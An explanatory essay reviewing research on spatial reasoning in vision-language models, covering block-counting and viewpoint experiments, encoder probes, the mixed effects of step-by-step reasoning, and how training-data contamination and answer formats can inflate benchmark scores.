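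Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, gave models tests from psychology in both pictures and text. In some tasks, a model followed a walk through a simulated environment and then had to estimate directions, choose the right map or find a shortcut. One version showed the view from the ground, another a simplified map from above, and a third replaced the map with rows of characters. If a model fails with the ground-level pictures but succeeds with the characters, it probably has trouble interpreting the pictures.

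The models of 2024 did much better on some tests of attention and memory, especially when they received the tests as text. But on important navigation tasks, models that accept images were near chance even with the map. The map is flat, so trouble judging depth or perspective can't explain those failures. These models were also near chance at imagining the view from another position.

The text version of a visual problem can also be easier for reasons unrelated to vision. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' test of mental rotation, the pictures showed solid 3D shapes, while the text used flat patterns of characters. If a researcher gives a model the coordinates of a cup and a vase, the model can tell which is in front by comparing two numbers. Success would show that the model can relate "in front of" to coordinates, but not that it could apply the phrase to a layout it had worked out itself.

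### Which step fails?

More controlled experiments from 2026 used rendered objects, each made of 10 to 15 connected blocks in several colors. Sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received pictures of each object from two opposite sides. One task was to count the blocks of each color. People answered correctly for 93.3 percent of the objects, and the best model did so for 7.2 percent.

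An answer counted only if every color was right, so small errors could add up to a low score. But the 12 open models gave the correct number for only about a third of the colors present, even when the researchers asked about one color at a time. The researchers then changed the task in several ways to find out which step caused the errors, and they ran most of these tests on the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

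To test recognition, they displayed the same colored blocks as separate flat tiles. Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.0 to 52.4 percent, and to 89.8 percent when gold and yellow counted as one color. With the original objects, merging those two colors raised accuracy only to 6.0 percent. So the model could recognize and count colored squares fairly well, apart from confusing two similar colors. Most of the difficulty came from the solid object, in which blocks partly hide one another and the same block can appear in both pictures. The comparison doesn't show whether judging depth or matching the two views was harder.

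Another task did require a change of viewpoint. The model had to pick out the flat outline that didn't fit the object. Qwen and another open model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 51.5 percent, while always choosing the same answer position would give at most 37.3 percent. When the researchers let the two models write out much longer reasoning before answering, the average fell to 45.8 percent.

To test whether the model could combine facts, they fine-tuned it on the counts for 800 other objects, which raised its accuracy at counting every color to 68.6 percent. They then asked it which colors were the most common. It was right only 35.0 percent of the time from the pictures, but 74.2 percent when given its own earlier counts as text. For objects it had counted perfectly, its accuracy was 40.8 percent from the pictures and 99.4 percent from the text.

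The model could clearly apply the concept "most common", because it was almost never wrong when given correct counts. It could also produce those counts from the pictures. But when the question didn't ask for counts, it failed to count first and then use the result. This is neither a simple failure of perception nor a missing concept, and it may be easier to fix than either, since a user could ask for the counts first and then for the comparison.

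The researchers also trained probes, the simple classifiers that Gazak and colleagues used on pictures of dots, on the numbers that the language model receives from the image encoder. After training on 800 objects, a probe recovered all the counts for 65.0 percent of new objects. The comparison with the original model's 3.0 percent is a little unfair, because the probe had trained on the task and the model had not. After training on the same number of objects, the model did about as well as the probe. The language model had therefore received the necessary information from the start but had not learned to extract it.

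The researchers read 44 of the models' written chains of reasoning that ended in wrong answers, and 42 contained a mistake about what was in the picture. The probe results suggest that, for Qwen at least, such mistakes often occurred because the language model misinterpreted information the encoder had correctly supplied. Training the language model to use its existing encoder might therefore help more than giving it a better one.

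### Does more reasoning help with real photographs?

The block objects are as artificial as CLEVR's scenes, so models may fail on real photographs for different reasons. Wasi and colleagues found several mistakes in their own test that look perceptual. Models confused similar objects in crowded scenes, put partly hidden objects in the wrong order, and judged an object by its usual size even when the picture showed a different one. But they didn't test the models with the correct facts given as text, so some of these mistakes may have arisen after perception.

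Wasi and colleagues tested whether extra reasoning helps. Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy, with consistent gains only on orientation. A more elaborate system divided the work among several agents, with separate agents for tasks such as finding the objects, listing their properties and working out the relations. With this system, accuracy on open-ended questions rose by 36 points on orientation but fell by 24 points on depth and hidden objects. All the reported changes are multiples of four points, which suggests that they used only about 25 questions per category, so the exact sizes of the changes aren't reliable.

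The opposite results make sense if models tend to fail at different steps in the two categories. A model that correctly identifies which way each object points may still need several steps to compare them, and writing those steps out would help. If a model misjudges which object is nearer, every later step starts from that mistake.

Wasi and colleagues also conclude that models built to reason before answering consistently do better than their ordinary versions, but the paper's scores are more mixed. On multiple-choice questions, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than the ordinary version (52.9 percent against 48.3 percent), but the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower (43.4 percent against 52.5 percent).

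### High scores and undisclosed training data

Someone who wants a floor plan or help with a shelf has little reason to care how a model acquired the ability. If Gemini 4 Carbon can do the task on new apartments without fine-tuning, the user doesn't have to collect a training set for apartments. This contradicts the practical part of the critics' argument, that each new domain would need its own training set.

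It is much harder to tell whether the model's understanding carried over from other domains, because even a general model may have been trained extensively on similar tasks. The developers may have used many floor plans paired with photographs of the rooms, or millions of questions about simulated homes. Developers do add spatial examples on purpose, as the Qwen team did. A high score could therefore come from training on the data that the critics said would be necessary.

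Training data may also include the test itself. If a benchmark's photographs came from public websites, a model may have been trained on them, perhaps with text that gives away the answer. SpatiaLab allows a partial check because it combines web photographs with ones its team took. A model trained before the benchmark's release could not have learned from the team's photographs unless they had already appeared elsewhere. If it did much better on the web photographs than on equally difficult questions about the team's, familiarity would be a likely reason.

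Low scores are easier to interpret in one respect, since a model that fails has not made up for its weakness with practice. But they can also result from a bad question format or an answer key that uses another frame of reference. A high score can come from the format alone. In the block experiments, the researchers deliberately made the third option correct on every multiple-choice question about an object's size. One model, given no pictures, scored 100 percent by always choosing that option.

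A stronger test would vary how familiar the task is as well as using new photographs, because a model may have practiced the same task on thousands of similar ones. Researchers could ask a model to draw an apartment's plan from photographs, then ask which way someone would turn when leaving the bedroom for the kitchen, and then repeat that question with every photograph mirrored. A model that had worked out the layout should give consistent answers to all three, with left and right reversed in the last. A model that had mainly learned to produce plausible plans could draw a good plan and still fail the other two tasks.
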